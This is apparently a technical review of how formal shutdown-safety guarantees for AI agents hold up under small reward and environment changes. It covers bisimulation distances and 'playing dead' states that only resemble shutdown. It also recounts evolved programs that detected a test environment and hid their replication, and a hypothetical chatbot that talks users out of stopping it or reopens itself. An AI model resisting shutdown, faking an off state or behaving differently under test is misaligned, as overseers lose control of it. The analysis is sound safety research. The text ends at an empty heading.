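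A developer usually cannot get a learned reward that never reverses a strict preference between two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem on this by Skalse and other researchers. Under this theorem, if the set of possible policies is rich enough, such a reward must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is indifferent between all policies. An imperfect reward will therefore nearly always reverse some pair, though not necessarily accepting and refusing shutdown. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that knowing a reversed pair exists is not enough to tell whether the agent's eventual behavior will be harmful, which depends on how severe the reversals are.

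*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which compares rewards without training an agent on them. EPIC first adjusts each reward by its averages over states and actions, so that any potential-based shaping cancels. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Since correlation ignores scale, two rewards that differ only in shaping or positive scaling have a distance of zero.

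Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for one reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) under the other, where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the reward under which the loss is measured. K reflects how well the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies meet. If the robot starts at a request, and requests make up 1 in 10,000 of the chosen transitions, K is at least 10,000. For a reward of size 1 and γ = 0.99, the EPIC distance must then be below about 0.0000000125 to guarantee a loss smaller than the robot's margin of 0.2. EPIC removes the problem of shaping, but rare requests cause as much difficulty as before. A developer can include more requests, though, because the chosen transitions need not occur in training.

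Skalse and colleagues go further with STARC, a family of distances that take the environment into account. A STARC distance first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes shaping and any other change that leaves the expected reward for each action the same. It then divides each by its size and measures the difference. One standard form replaces the reward for each action with how much better or worse the action is than following some fixed policy π:

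standard reward = expected reward − V(current state) + γ × expected V(next state),

where V is the value of following π. If π always accepts shutdown and otherwise works, the robot's standard reward is 0 for accepting, 0 for staying off and 0 for working. For refusing, it is 0.008 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is the margin with a minus sign. The reward with the −98 has exactly the same standard form.

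For every STARC distance d, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant U for the environment such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy B at least as highly as policy A,

true value of A − true value of B ≤ U × (best true value − worst true value) × d.

This bound covers any pair of policies, including those far from optimal. There is also a matching lower bound, so if d is large, the learned reward must rank some policy above a substantially better one. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, up to constants. EPIC lacks this property because it compares the loss with the size of the reward rather than with how much the agent's choices can matter. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and up to 0.873 for the STARC distances.

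If the starting state is ordinary work, a robot that refuses every shutdown request has a regret of only 0.24%, so the STARC bound must be below that to rule out such a robot. If the robot starts at the request, any bound below 20% rules out refusal by a robot that is optimal for the learned reward. But developers would have to calculate the STARC distance accurately, and they don't know the true reward, which the calculation requires. Sampling can also introduce large errors. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, when the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked several other rewards sensibly, so sampling may be good enough to choose between reward models but not to certify that one is safe.

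### Perturbations and permutations

The counting result of Turner and colleagues counts permutations, which rearrange the rewards among the states and can change a state's reward by as much as the gap between the highest and the lowest. A perturbation changes the rewards only slightly, so the result does not show that small reward errors are dangerous.

Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future and can settle in any of ten states, one of which is off. The off state gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give 0. These rewards can be assigned to the states in ten ways, nine of which make the agent avoid shutdown. But under the original assignment, shutdown remains best as long as every reward changes by less than 0.5. If the off state instead gives 0.501 and the others give 0.5, nine of the ten assignments still make the agent avoid shutdown, but an error just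 above 0.0005 in each reward can now do so too. The count is the same for the robust reward and the fragile one, so a developer can't use it to tell which they have.

The permutation result supports a prediction about agents whose goals nobody has chosen carefully. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, suggesting that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most goals conflict with ours. Counting arrangements of outcomes supports a claim about probability only if the arrangements are roughly equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes this assumption explicit by considering randomly generated agents, for which rearranging the outcomes does not change the probabilities. Designers do not choose rewards at random, but Turner and colleagues warn that it may still be hard to specify a reward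 that does not encourage power-seeking.

For a learned reward, the training data determine which of the two arguments applies. In their proof, Krakovna and Kramar swap the rewards for shutdown and another state, neither of which the agent saw in training. The new reward has the same average error on the training data as the old one, however much the two differ in the worst case, but the agent now avoids shutdown. If the data include no shutdowns, a developer therefore cannot assume that a reward that fits well is only a small perturbation of the intended one, and the permutation argument for caution applies. Data on shutdown and its alternatives would rule out such swaps, and the developer could then compare the remaining errors with the margin.

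## Small changes to the environment of a near-optimal agent

Gunter and colleagues compare whole settings, such as the parcel robot's two warehouses, using a distance between MDPs based on bisimulation, which defines when two states are interchangeable. The distance accounts for both rewards and transition probabilities, and it can be used even when the states of the two MDPs don't match one to one.

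### When two states are interchangeable

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. This definition is circular, but a simple procedure finds the classes. It starts with all the states in one group and splits them wherever some action earns different rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching another group under the same action, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The remaining groups are the classes. For example, being off in the charging dock and being off in the repair shop are bisimilar states for a robot if it earns nothing and stays off in both.

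Exact bisimulation is too strict for comparing real settings. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004) that transition probabilities usually come from experiments or rough estimates, and that the slightest difference between them makes two states count as different. If the off switch fails 5% of the time in one aisle and 5.1% in another, the two situations are not bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance that is zero when two states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as their rewards and transitions diverge.

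### The distance between two states

For states s and t, the bisimulation distance is

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × W.

The weight c_R applies to the immediate reward, and c_T to what happens next. Gunter and colleagues require the two weights to add up to 1, with c_T at least as large as the discount factor γ. The natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, which gives 0.1 and 0.9 for the parcel robot.

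W is the Wasserstein distance between the two probability distributions over next states. Each distribution can be pictured as one kilogram of sand heaped on the states in proportion to their probabilities. Moving sand from one state to another takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between the states, and W is the least work needed to turn the first set of heaps into the second. W is therefore small when two actions lead to different but very similar states.

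The moving costs are themselves bisimulation distances, so this definition is circular too. The solution is to start with every distance at zero, apply the formula to every pair of states, and repeat with the new distances. Each round multiplies the largest possible remaining error by c_T, so the distances converge.

Ferns and colleagues prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between the states divided by c_R. With γ = 0.99 and c_R = 0.01, a distance of 0.001 allows the optimal values to differ by up to 0.1.

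### From states to whole MDPs

*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) applies the same formula to two states from different MDPs that have the same actions. Each state uses the rewards and transition probabilities of its own MDP, and the sand moves from the states of one MDP to the states of the other.

In the second warehouse, the off switch fails one time in twenty. We now assume that the robot earns 12 for pressing it, whether or not it works. We call this warehouse's states Asked₂ and Off₂. The distance between Off and Off₂ is zero, because the robot earns nothing in either state and cannot leave it.

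Off and Asked₂ differ most when the robot presses the switch, which earns 0 in Off and 12 in Asked₂. The first round therefore gives a distance of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. In the second round, the 5% chance of remaining in Asked₂ adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.054. With further rounds, the distance converges to about 1.257.

In Asked and Asked₂ the rewards are identical, so only the transitions matter. Pressing the switch puts all the sand on Off in the first warehouse, but 95% on Off₂ and 5% on Asked₂ in the second. Moving the 95% from Off to Off₂ is free, and moving the 5% from Off to Asked₂ costs 0.05 × 1.257 = 0.063. After weighting by 0.9, the distance is 0.057. The four distances are:

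| | Asked₂ | Off₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 0.057 | 1.2 |
| Off | 1.257 | 0 |

The bound on values is exact here. The optimal value is 12 in Asked and about 12.57 in Asked₂, and a tenth of the difference is 0.057.

Gunter and colleagues measure the distance between the two MDPs with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the nearest state in the other. For the two warehouses, it is 0.057.

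One unusual state can dominate the Hausdorff distance. Song and colleagues compare a maze of four squares with a copy in which an obstacle blocks one square. Three squares in the first maze have counterparts in the second at distances of 10, 5 and 0, but the blocked square is 20 away from everything in the second maze, so the Hausdorff distance is 20. Their alternative spreads weight equally over each MDP's states and calculates the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 8.75 for these mazes. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) mentions both methods as typical. The averaging method suits Song and colleagues' purpose of finding old tasks that help an agent learn a new one. The Hausdorff distance is the better choice for shutdown because a single new state in which refusing earns a high reward could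 undo the guarantee, and an average over thousands of states would hide it.

Distances between MDPs are useful in a proof only if they satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. Gunter and colleagues give a proof, but for individual states they assume the inequality already holds inside the Wasserstein term, which is computed from those same state distances. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) avoids this circularity by proving the inequality for each round of the calculation in turn.

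### The stability theorem

Suppose an MDP M is (N, ε)-safe, so that every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe set within N expected steps. Gunter and colleagues' theorem says that there is then a number δ between 0 and 1, depending on M, with the following property. Any MDP M′ with the same actions and discount factor is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if

- the Hausdorff distance between M and M′ is less than δ, and
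- the safe set of M′ is √δ-isolated, meaning that every state outside it is more than √δ away from every state inside it.

The parcel robot's first warehouse is (11, 1)-safe, so in any warehouse similar enough to meet both conditions, every 0.5-optimal policy shuts the robot down within 12 expected steps.

Since δ is less than 1, √δ is larger than δ. If δ is one millionth, no state outside the safe set may come within √δ, or one thousandth, of shutdown, which is a thousand times the permitted change in the MDP. The theorem is false without isolation, because a tiny change could create a state that closely resembles shutdown but the agent can leave.

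The theorem also assumes that the safe states of M′ are the ones that resemble the safe states of M. If the robot could be off in two clearly different ways in the first warehouse, and a developer counted only one of them as safe in the second warehouse, the distance could be zero and the robot might still never reach the safe set.

The values of one extra step and half of ε are arbitrary. Gunter and colleagues remark that for any positive η₁ and η₂, however small, M′ is (N + η₂, ε − η₁)-safe if δ is small enough. The loss in the guarantee therefore shrinks to zero as the change in the MDP does. Provided the safe set stays isolated, small changes can suddenly add new pairs (N, ε) for which an MDP is safe, but can remove existing pairs only gradually.

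### How the proof works

The proof first merges each class of bisimilar states in M into one state, which gives a smaller MDP, M₀. The smallest distance between distinct states of M₀, κ, is positive. If δ is less than κ/2, each state of M′ lies within δ of exactly one state of M₀, because two states of M₀ both within δ of it would be less than κ apart.

This matching allows an intermediate MDP, M₁, in which each state of M′ has the rewards and transition probabilities of its counterpart in M₀. M₁ behaves like M, and because it has the same states as M′, any policy for M′ is also a policy for M₁, and vice versa. It remains to show that a near-optimal policy in M′ is also near-optimal in M₁, and that it takes about as long to reach the safe set in both.

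Comparing shutdown times requires a bound on how much each transition probability changes. Suppose that any two states that do not correspond to each other are more than √δ apart. Any probability that M′ and M₁ send to different states must then be moved more than √δ to make their transitions match. The sum of probability moved times distance is less than δ, apart from a factor of 1/c_T that Gunter and colleagues leave out. Less than δ/√δ = √δ of the probability therefore has to move, so no transition probability changes by more than √δ.

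The expected time to shutdown is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the agent is still outside the safe set after k steps. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities between unsafe states under the agent's policy, these terms are the row sums of the identity matrix, P, P² and so on. A small enough change in every entry of P changes the expected time by at most one step.

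### When one state becomes two

The bound of √δ relies on an assumption that fails in the paper's illustration of the theorem, where one state of M splits into two near-duplicates in M′. Suppose the operator of the second warehouse may ask the robot to shut down in two places, by the dock or by the door. Both correspond to the single Asked state of the first warehouse, so they are less than 2δ apart, which for small δ is much less than √δ. Moving probability from one to the other therefore barely changes the bisimulation distance. In M₁, a robot that keeps sorting might move from the dock to the door, while in M′ it stays at the dock. The probability of going from dock to door then differs by 1 rather than by at most √δ, although the bisimulation distance is close to zero.

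Comparing the transition probabilities class by class fixes this step. Moving probability between the dock and the door adds almost nothing to W, but moving it from either of them to Off adds at least κ − δ per unit. If δ is small enough that κ − δ > √δ, the total probability of each class changes by less than √δ. Ferns and colleagues prove the corresponding result for duplicates at distance zero, where W depends only on how much probability goes to each class.

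Besides having equal totals, M₁ must divide each class's probability between the duplicates in the same proportions as M′ does, because a policy may press the switch at the door but not at the dock. M₁ still behaves like M at the level of classes, and each of its transition probabilities is now within √δ of its value in M′. This step also uses isolation, which ensures that the states corresponding to Off are either all inside the safe set or all outside it.

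The same repair shows why near-optimality carries over from M′ to M₁. Gunter and colleagues appeal to the properties of the distance, but Ferns and colleagues' bound covers only optimal values, and *MICo* (2021) notes that bisimulation distances may give little information about how similarly states behave under an arbitrary policy. After the repair, M₁ and M′ have the same states, nearly equal rewards and nearly equal transition probabilities, so any fixed policy has nearly the same value in both. If δ is small enough, a policy that loses less than ε/2 in M′ therefore loses less than ε in M₁.

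The argument for merging bisimilar states has a separate gap. Gunter and colleagues argue that merging does not change the longest expected time to shutdown. If a policy acts differently in two bisimilar states, they replace both actions with the one taken in the state from which shutdown takes longer, and claim that the policy stays ε-optimal. Suppose the dock and the door are bisimilar, and a robot sorts at the dock, which takes it to the door, where it presses the switch. It loses 0.2 at the dock and nothing at the door, so it is 0.3-optimal. Shutdown takes longer from the dock, so the replacement policy sorts in both places. It then never shuts down and loses 2, which is too much for it to be 0.3-optimal.

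Duplicate states give an agent a form of memory, so the robot by the door behaves as if it remembered having refused once. If policies had to be deterministic, this memory would make the theorem false. With one Asked state, the only deterministic policies would be to press at once or to sort forever. Sorting forever loses 2, so the MDP would be (1, 1.9)-safe. With seven copies of Asked in a row, a robot can sort six times and press on the seventh step at a loss of about 0.94. The two MDPs are at distance zero, so the theorem would wrongly guarantee shutdown within two steps.

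Gunter and colleagues allow random choices, which removes the problem in this example. Even without memory, a robot that sorts with a suitable probability at every step waits much longer than seven steps for the same loss. But their proof does not show that random choices always make up for the lack of memory. The simplest fix is to require of M from the start that every near-optimal policy, including those that use memory, reaches the safe set within N expected steps. For the parcel robot this requirement is no stricter, since with or without memory it takes at most 11 steps if it never loses more than 1.

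### How small the change must be

The theorem says that a suitable δ exists without saying how large it is. Standard matrix perturbation gives an estimate, although no such formula appears in the paper. Let n be the number of states outside the safe set. If each transition probability between them changes by at most √δ, each row of the matrix P changes by at most n√δ in total, and the expected time to shutdown is at most

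N / (1 − nN√δ).

This is at most N + 1 if

δ ≤ 1 / (nN(N + 1))².

With ten unsafe states and N = 10, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

The class-by-class comparison does better, because it limits the total probability that moves in each row. A row then changes by at most 2√δ however many states there are, and the condition becomes δ ≤ 1/(2N(N + 1))². Some values of the two limits are:

| Unsafe states (n) | N | Limit on δ, each transition separately | Limit on δ, class by class |
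|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both formulas ignore the transition weight c_T, which matters little when γ is close to 1. They also cover only the time to shutdown. δ may have to be even smaller for near-optimality to carry over, especially when γ is close to 1.

These are sufficient conditions, and a much larger change may be harmless. For the parcel robot, with one unsafe state and N = 11, the first formula gives a δ of about 0.00006. The second warehouse is at a distance of 0.057, about a thousand times that limit. Its switch fails one time in twenty, and it could fail only about once in 19,000 presses to be within the limit. Yet even with the less reliable switch, every 0.5-optimal policy shuts the robot down within about 3.5 steps on average, far sooner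 than the theorem's 12.

Much of this pessimism comes from the square root. The proof assumes only that different classes are more than √δ apart, but Off and Asked₂ are 1.257 apart. The switch changes the probability of remaining in Asked by at most its failure rate, so applying the perturbation bound directly to it allows up to one failure in 132 presses. The theorem would be more useful to an engineer if it used the actual distances between classes.

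But those distances can also be very small. If two states in M differ by only 0.001, the proof can separate their classes only when δ is less than about one millionth. A large model of a real building would probably contain many such pairs, most of them irrelevant to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their theorem. Their distance can compare MDPs whose states no longer group in the same way, but the theorem does not cover them.

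### Computing the distance

To apply the theorem, a developer must show that the distance between the two MDPs is below δ. For MDPs with n₁ and n₂ states, Song and colleagues give a worst-case running time proportional to

(number of actions) × n₁² × n₂² × (n₁ + n₂) × log(n₁ + n₂) × ln η / ln c_T,

where η is the permitted error in the distance. With ten actions, 1,000 states in each MDP, γ = 0.99 and an error of 10⁻⁷, which is about what a δ of 8 × 10⁻⁷ calls for, this comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, ignoring constant factors. If every action has a certain outcome, there is no sand to divide, and the figure falls to about 2 × 10¹⁰. A thousand states is still tiny compared with the number of situations that a real robot may meet.

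Ferns and colleagues propose a version of the distance that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute in their experiments. It replaces W with the difference in the probabilities of reaching each exact bisimulation class. It doesn't help here, because the slightest change puts a state and its counterpart in different classes. If the parcel robot's rewards are divided by 12 so that they run from 0 to 1, the fast version puts Asked and Asked₂ 0.9 apart, while the full distance is less than 0.005.

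*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) offers two approximations for large problems, one from samples and one that a neural network can learn. Both apply to deterministic environments, and the paper's new version of the distance depends on one particular policy, whereas the theorem covers every near-optimal policy. *MICo* notes that sample-based estimates of the usual distance are generally biased. Tao and colleagues derive an explicit number of samples for a given accuracy, so a developer could at least work out whether an accuracy of one in ten million is feasible. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that the distance between two states corresponds to the value of a robust MDP, in which transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent plans for the worst case.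 Methods for solving robust MDPs could therefore also compute the distance.

When the two MDPs have the same states, a developer can avoid calculating the distance by using an upper bound that Tao and colleagues prove, which depends only on the largest changes in reward and in transition probability. The bound takes little computation but is very loose. For the two warehouses it gives 5.4 after conversion to the weights used here, almost a hundred times the true distance of 0.057. If δ is already a millionth or less, few real changes would pass this test.

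### Reward scale and near-optimality

Bisimulation distances depend on the scale of the rewards, although the robot's decisions do not. The parcel robot's Asked state is 1.2 away from Off, and it is also 1.2 away from the Asked state of a copy whose rewards are twice as large. Gunter and colleagues suggest rescaling the two reward functions relative to each other so that the states match as closely as possible, but they note that the best scaling may shrink one of the functions to zero.

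Scaling both warehouses' rewards by the same factor can make the theorem inapplicable. In the original units, Off₂ is isolated enough because its distance from Asked₂, 1.257, is well above the square root of the distance between the warehouses, √0.057, or about 0.24. If both rewards are 1,200 times smaller, the distance between the warehouses falls to about 0.00005 and the distance between Off₂ and Asked₂ to about 0.001. Since √0.00005 is about 0.007, Off₂ is no longer isolated enough for any δ that exceeds the distance between the warehouses. The ratio of the two distances does not depend on the units, which is another reason to state the theorem in terms of the actual distances between classes.

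A developer must also know the reward function that the agent pursues and show that the agent is near-optimal for it in the new setting. The theorem applies even if the reward doesn't reflect what people want, for example if it favors shutdown only because the agent discounts the future heavily. But if training has given the agent a different goal from the one the developer wrote down, the agent is not near-optimal for the written goal, and the theorem guarantees nothing about its behavior.

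Gunter and colleagues consider near-optimal agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely, but are more hopeful about constrained settings such as chess or the board game Diplomacy. The agent does not need to observe its whole environment, because ε-optimality concerns only the reward it earns, but near-optimality is probably harder to prove when its view is partial. One way to model such an agent is to treat its beliefs about its environment as states. This can enormously increase the number of states and make both the near-optimality proof and the distance calculation harder.

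## Playing dead: states that almost count as shutdown

Gunter and colleagues require the safe set to be isolated in order to rule out what they call "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that only resembles shutdown. They give an example in which playing dead makes a safe MDP unsafe, even when the change to the environment is arbitrarily small.

### The counterexample

The example starts from any (N, ε)-safe MDP with a single safe state, Off, where the agent earns nothing. Gunter and colleagues add a state, which we can call Standby. Most actions in Standby earn nothing and leave the agent where it is, just as in Off. But one action earns a tiny reward δ and, with probability δ, returns the agent to an ordinary state where it can earn more. The only other change is that every transition that used to lead from an ordinary state to Off now leads to Standby.

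Let d be the bisimulation distance between Off and Standby, with the weights c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two states are more than 1 apart. Off and Standby differ only in the action that allows escape. Its reward differs by δ, which adds (1 − γ)δ to the distance. In Off, all the sand stays on Off. In Standby, a share 1 − δ stays on Standby and a share δ goes to the ordinary state, so matching the two heaps costs at most (1 − δ)d + δ. Therefore

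d ≤ (1 − γ)δ + γ[(1 − δ)d + δ] = δ + γ(1 − δ)d,

which rearranges to

d ≤ δ / (1 − γ + γδ).

With γ = 0.9, ten states and ε = 0.2, the construction works for any δ below 0.0002. If δ is 0.0001, Standby is at most about 0.001 away from Off, and an agent that keeps trying to escape stays there for 10,000 steps on average. Each ordinary state is even closer to its original, because it differs only in leading to Standby instead of Off. The Hausdorff distance between the two MDPs is therefore also at most about 0.001.

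Gunter and colleagues correctly conclude that no near-optimal policy reaches the safe set in the new MDP, but no other policy reaches it either, because no transition from outside leads there any more. The agent may have the same goal as before and press the same switch. The example therefore shows how a change to the environment can defeat safety, as if someone had rewired an off switch to put the machine to sleep, but it doesn't show an agent becoming less willing to shut down.

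The proof's further claim that near-optimal agents keep returning to ordinary states is too strong. With the numbers above, the chance of escape is worth at most 0.01 to an agent in Standby, because the rewards that follow are so distant. An agent that never tries to escape loses no more than that, so it is still 0.2-optimal. The best policy leaves Standby, but many near-optimal policies stay there forever and count as unsafe only because the agent could leave.

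How closely Standby resembles Off depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. At γ = 0.9, an agent gives almost no weight to what happens 10,000 steps from now. For the same δ, the bound on the distance between the two states rises from 0.001 at γ = 0.9 to about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.09 at γ = 0.999.

The distance also depends on the agent's rewards and prospects, not on what an operator sees. A robot with a one-in-ten chance of waking at each step may look just as inactive as one in Standby, but it can be as far as 0.53 from Off. Isolation does not necessarily rule out such a brief imitation of shutdown. But if the original setting has no similar state, the new setting is too different for the theorem to apply.

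### When the agent prefers the copy

In a variant of the example, the agent can still reach Off but does slightly better by choosing Standby. Suppose the parcel robot has an off switch at the front and another at the back. Pressing either earns 12 and leads to Off, so the MDP is (11, 1)-safe, as it was with one switch. In a new warehouse, the back switch leads to Standby. The robot earns nothing there, but each attempt to sort has a 0.0001 chance of returning it to Asked, where it can press a switch and earn 12 again.

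Pressing the front switch is worth 12, and pressing the back switch is worth about 12.01. The best policy is to press the back switch, try to wake up (which takes 10,000 steps on average), and then press the back switch again. A robot that follows this policy never reaches Off. Since this policy is ε-optimal for every ε, the new MDP is not (N, ε)-safe for any N or ε. However, a robot that always presses the front switch loses less than 0.01 and shuts down on its first step.

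The two warehouses are only about 0.001 apart. The warehouse with the unreliable switch is more than fifty times as far from the original, yet every 0.5-optimal policy still shuts the robot down quickly there. A developer therefore cannot judge a change by its size alone and must also check whether it creates a state like Standby.

Making Standby less attractive helps only partly. If the back switch earns 11.98 instead of 12, the front switch is better by about 0.01, so for ε up to 0.01, every ε-optimal policy eventually reaches Off. But N still has to be more than 10,000, because the definition covers every starting state and a robot that starts in Standby takes at least that long to leave. This is true even if the robot would never choose to enter Standby.

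A change to the reward alone cannot create this failure, because every switch that led to Off before the change still does. If the original MDP already contained a state like Standby, its (N, ε)-safety meant that every ε-optimal policy reached Off from there too, within N expected steps. A wrong reward can still make the robot prefer Standby, but only if the error is large enough to overcome the margin. When the back switch earns 11.98, the guarantee for reward changes covers any error below 0.0005. There is no such threshold when a change to the environment creates Standby and both switches earn 12, because any chance of waking, however small, makes the back switch slightly better.

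### The organisms that stopped replicating

The name "playing dead" comes from an experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The researcher Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately from this advantage, so he tried to stop replication rates from rising. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, placed the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system then deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

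Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

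This anecdote is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions, and they give no figures for it. It shows that selection can produce such behavior without any planning by the organisms, but not how often. It also differs from the formal example because the organisms behaved differently in the test environment than in the normal one, while an agent can enter and leave Standby within a single environment, without detecting a test.

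In both cases, though, a short test can miss the problem. If a robot in Standby tries to leave at every step, an operator who watches it for 1,000 steps has less than a 10% chance of seeing it wake, and would have to watch for about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance. Ofria finally solved his problem by checking the organisms continuously rather than by improving the test again, which suggests monitoring the robot in use as well as testing it.

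### What the definition lets through

Even when no state resembles shutdown, (N, ε)-safety limits only the expected number of steps before the agent shuts down. It doesn't restrict what the agent does before then, so the agent may resist shutdown or persuade its operator to withdraw the request. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that shutdown may come too late.

They suggest that developers can add further conditions to the safe set, for example by counting only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment. But a robot that switches off after four minutes and one that switches off after six both earn nothing from then on and stay off, so the bisimulation distance between their states is zero. Only the first state is in the safe set, so the set is not isolated and their stability theorem does not apply. To avoid this, a developer would have to give late shutdown a different reward, or use a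 distance that also compares whether states count as safe.

A large N makes the definition very easy to satisfy. Gunter and colleagues point out that any MDP becomes safe if every transition gains a 1/N chance of leading to shutdown. Every policy then reaches the safe set within N expected steps, including policies that do all they can to stay on. With N = 10,000, an agent that otherwise resists shutdown has a 37% chance of still running after 10,000 steps and a 5% chance after 30,000.

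The calculation for Standby also gives the size of this change, since both add a small chance of moving to a very different state. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is less than 0.001. So changes of about 0.001 can make a dangerous MDP formally safe or a safe one unsafe. A developer can avoid the meaningless guarantee by fixing an acceptable N in advance. If N is 12, the trick requires a one-in-twelve chance of shutdown at every step, which would make most agents useless.

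### A stricter definition

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose a stricter standard called shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent always shuts down when a person asks it to.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if it continued.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so the agent cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

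Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it can open a new chat window after being told to shut down. Influencing the user violates vigilance if it prevents a request the user ought to make, and opening the new window violates obedience. Neither necessarily violates (N, ε)-safety, provided the chatbot shuts down soon enough afterwards.

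Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the person an average outcome of at least zero, the neutral level. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition requires that outcome to be worth at least zero.

Neither standard implies the other. An instructable agent may work forever if nobody asks it to stop, while (N, ε)-safety requires it to shut down eventually even without a request. Instructability also describes one policy with one person, whereas (N, ε)-safety covers every near-optimal policy. Instructability depends on what counts as shutdown just as much as (N, ε)-safety does. A developer who mistook Standby for Off would wrongly judge the robot obedient. Carey and Everitt also note that switching off a system that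 runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

Some small changes break instructability, because it requires obedience and vigilance to hold with probability 1. If an off switch that always worked now fails once in a million times, the agent is no longer obedient. Vigilance can also fail when continuing and shutting down are equally good for the person, because the slightest change may mean they ought to ask for shutdown.

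The benefit to the person declines more gradually. Suppose their utility always lies between −B and B, and the agent has probability η of ignoring a request it should have obeyed. Each such failure lowers utility by at most 2B compared with shutdown, so if vigilance and caution still hold, expected utility is at least −2Bη by Carey and Everitt's argument. They defend the strict version by showing that any lapse in obedience or vigilance leaves the person worse off than shutdown under some change in what the person wants. But their proof makes the harm from a lapse as large as necessary, which a fixed limit on utility would prevent.

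Gunter and colleagues leave the stability of shutdown instructability to future work, and nobody seems to have proved a stability theorem for it since. The nearest result is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), where Nayebi designs an assistant that gives waiting for human approval priority over its task. Nayebi proves that the assistant meets the obedience condition, but assumes vigilance and caution. In a single round, the probability that the assistant acts without waiting, switches itself off, lies or has an irreversible effect grows at most in proportion to the errors in its learned utilities and its planning. This bound covers imperfect training but not a changed environment. Nayebi also assumes that an assistant always stays off once it is off, which rules out states like Standby.

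## A fixed policy, such as a language model, in a slightly changed environment

A language model that has finished training has a fixed policy, so predicting whether it will shut down doesn't require knowing its goal or showing that it is near-optimal. Gunter and colleagues prove a second stability theorem for fixed policies, in which they measure safety as the probability that the agent ever reaches the safe set. A model that shuts down in 99.9% of runs scores 0.999. The same model would fail (N, ε)-safety, because any chance of never shutting down makes the expected time to shutdown infinite. Language models would nearly always fail that test, since they give almost every reply some probability.

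### Conversations as points in space

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. In Gunter and colleagues' MDP, a state consists of the embedding at some chosen layer plus any facts about the world that are hidden from the model. The actions are tokens, and the policy is the model.

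Suppose a language model runs a hotel's booking system and receives the message "Please shut down now." The state contains the embedding of the conversation and a hidden fact, which is whether the manager or a tester sent the message. Each token of the reply lengthens the conversation and so leads to a new state. When the reply ends, the environment supplies the next input, such as another message or the result of a command. Hidden facts can affect that input but not the reply, because the policy depends only on the embedding. If the message had been "Please switch off now," the embeddings would have been slightly different.

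The shutdown probability accounts for all refusals, whatever their cause. Gunter and colleagues expect a pure language model to seek power mainly when it plays a character who seeks power. They worry more about agents built around a language model, such as a reinforcement learner that uses one internally.

A developer can estimate the shutdown probability by running the model many times in a sandbox. If the true probability is 0.9, 10,000 runs estimate it with a standard error of 0.003. The theorem concerns how far that probability can fall when the agent moves to a slightly different setting.

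### The theorem

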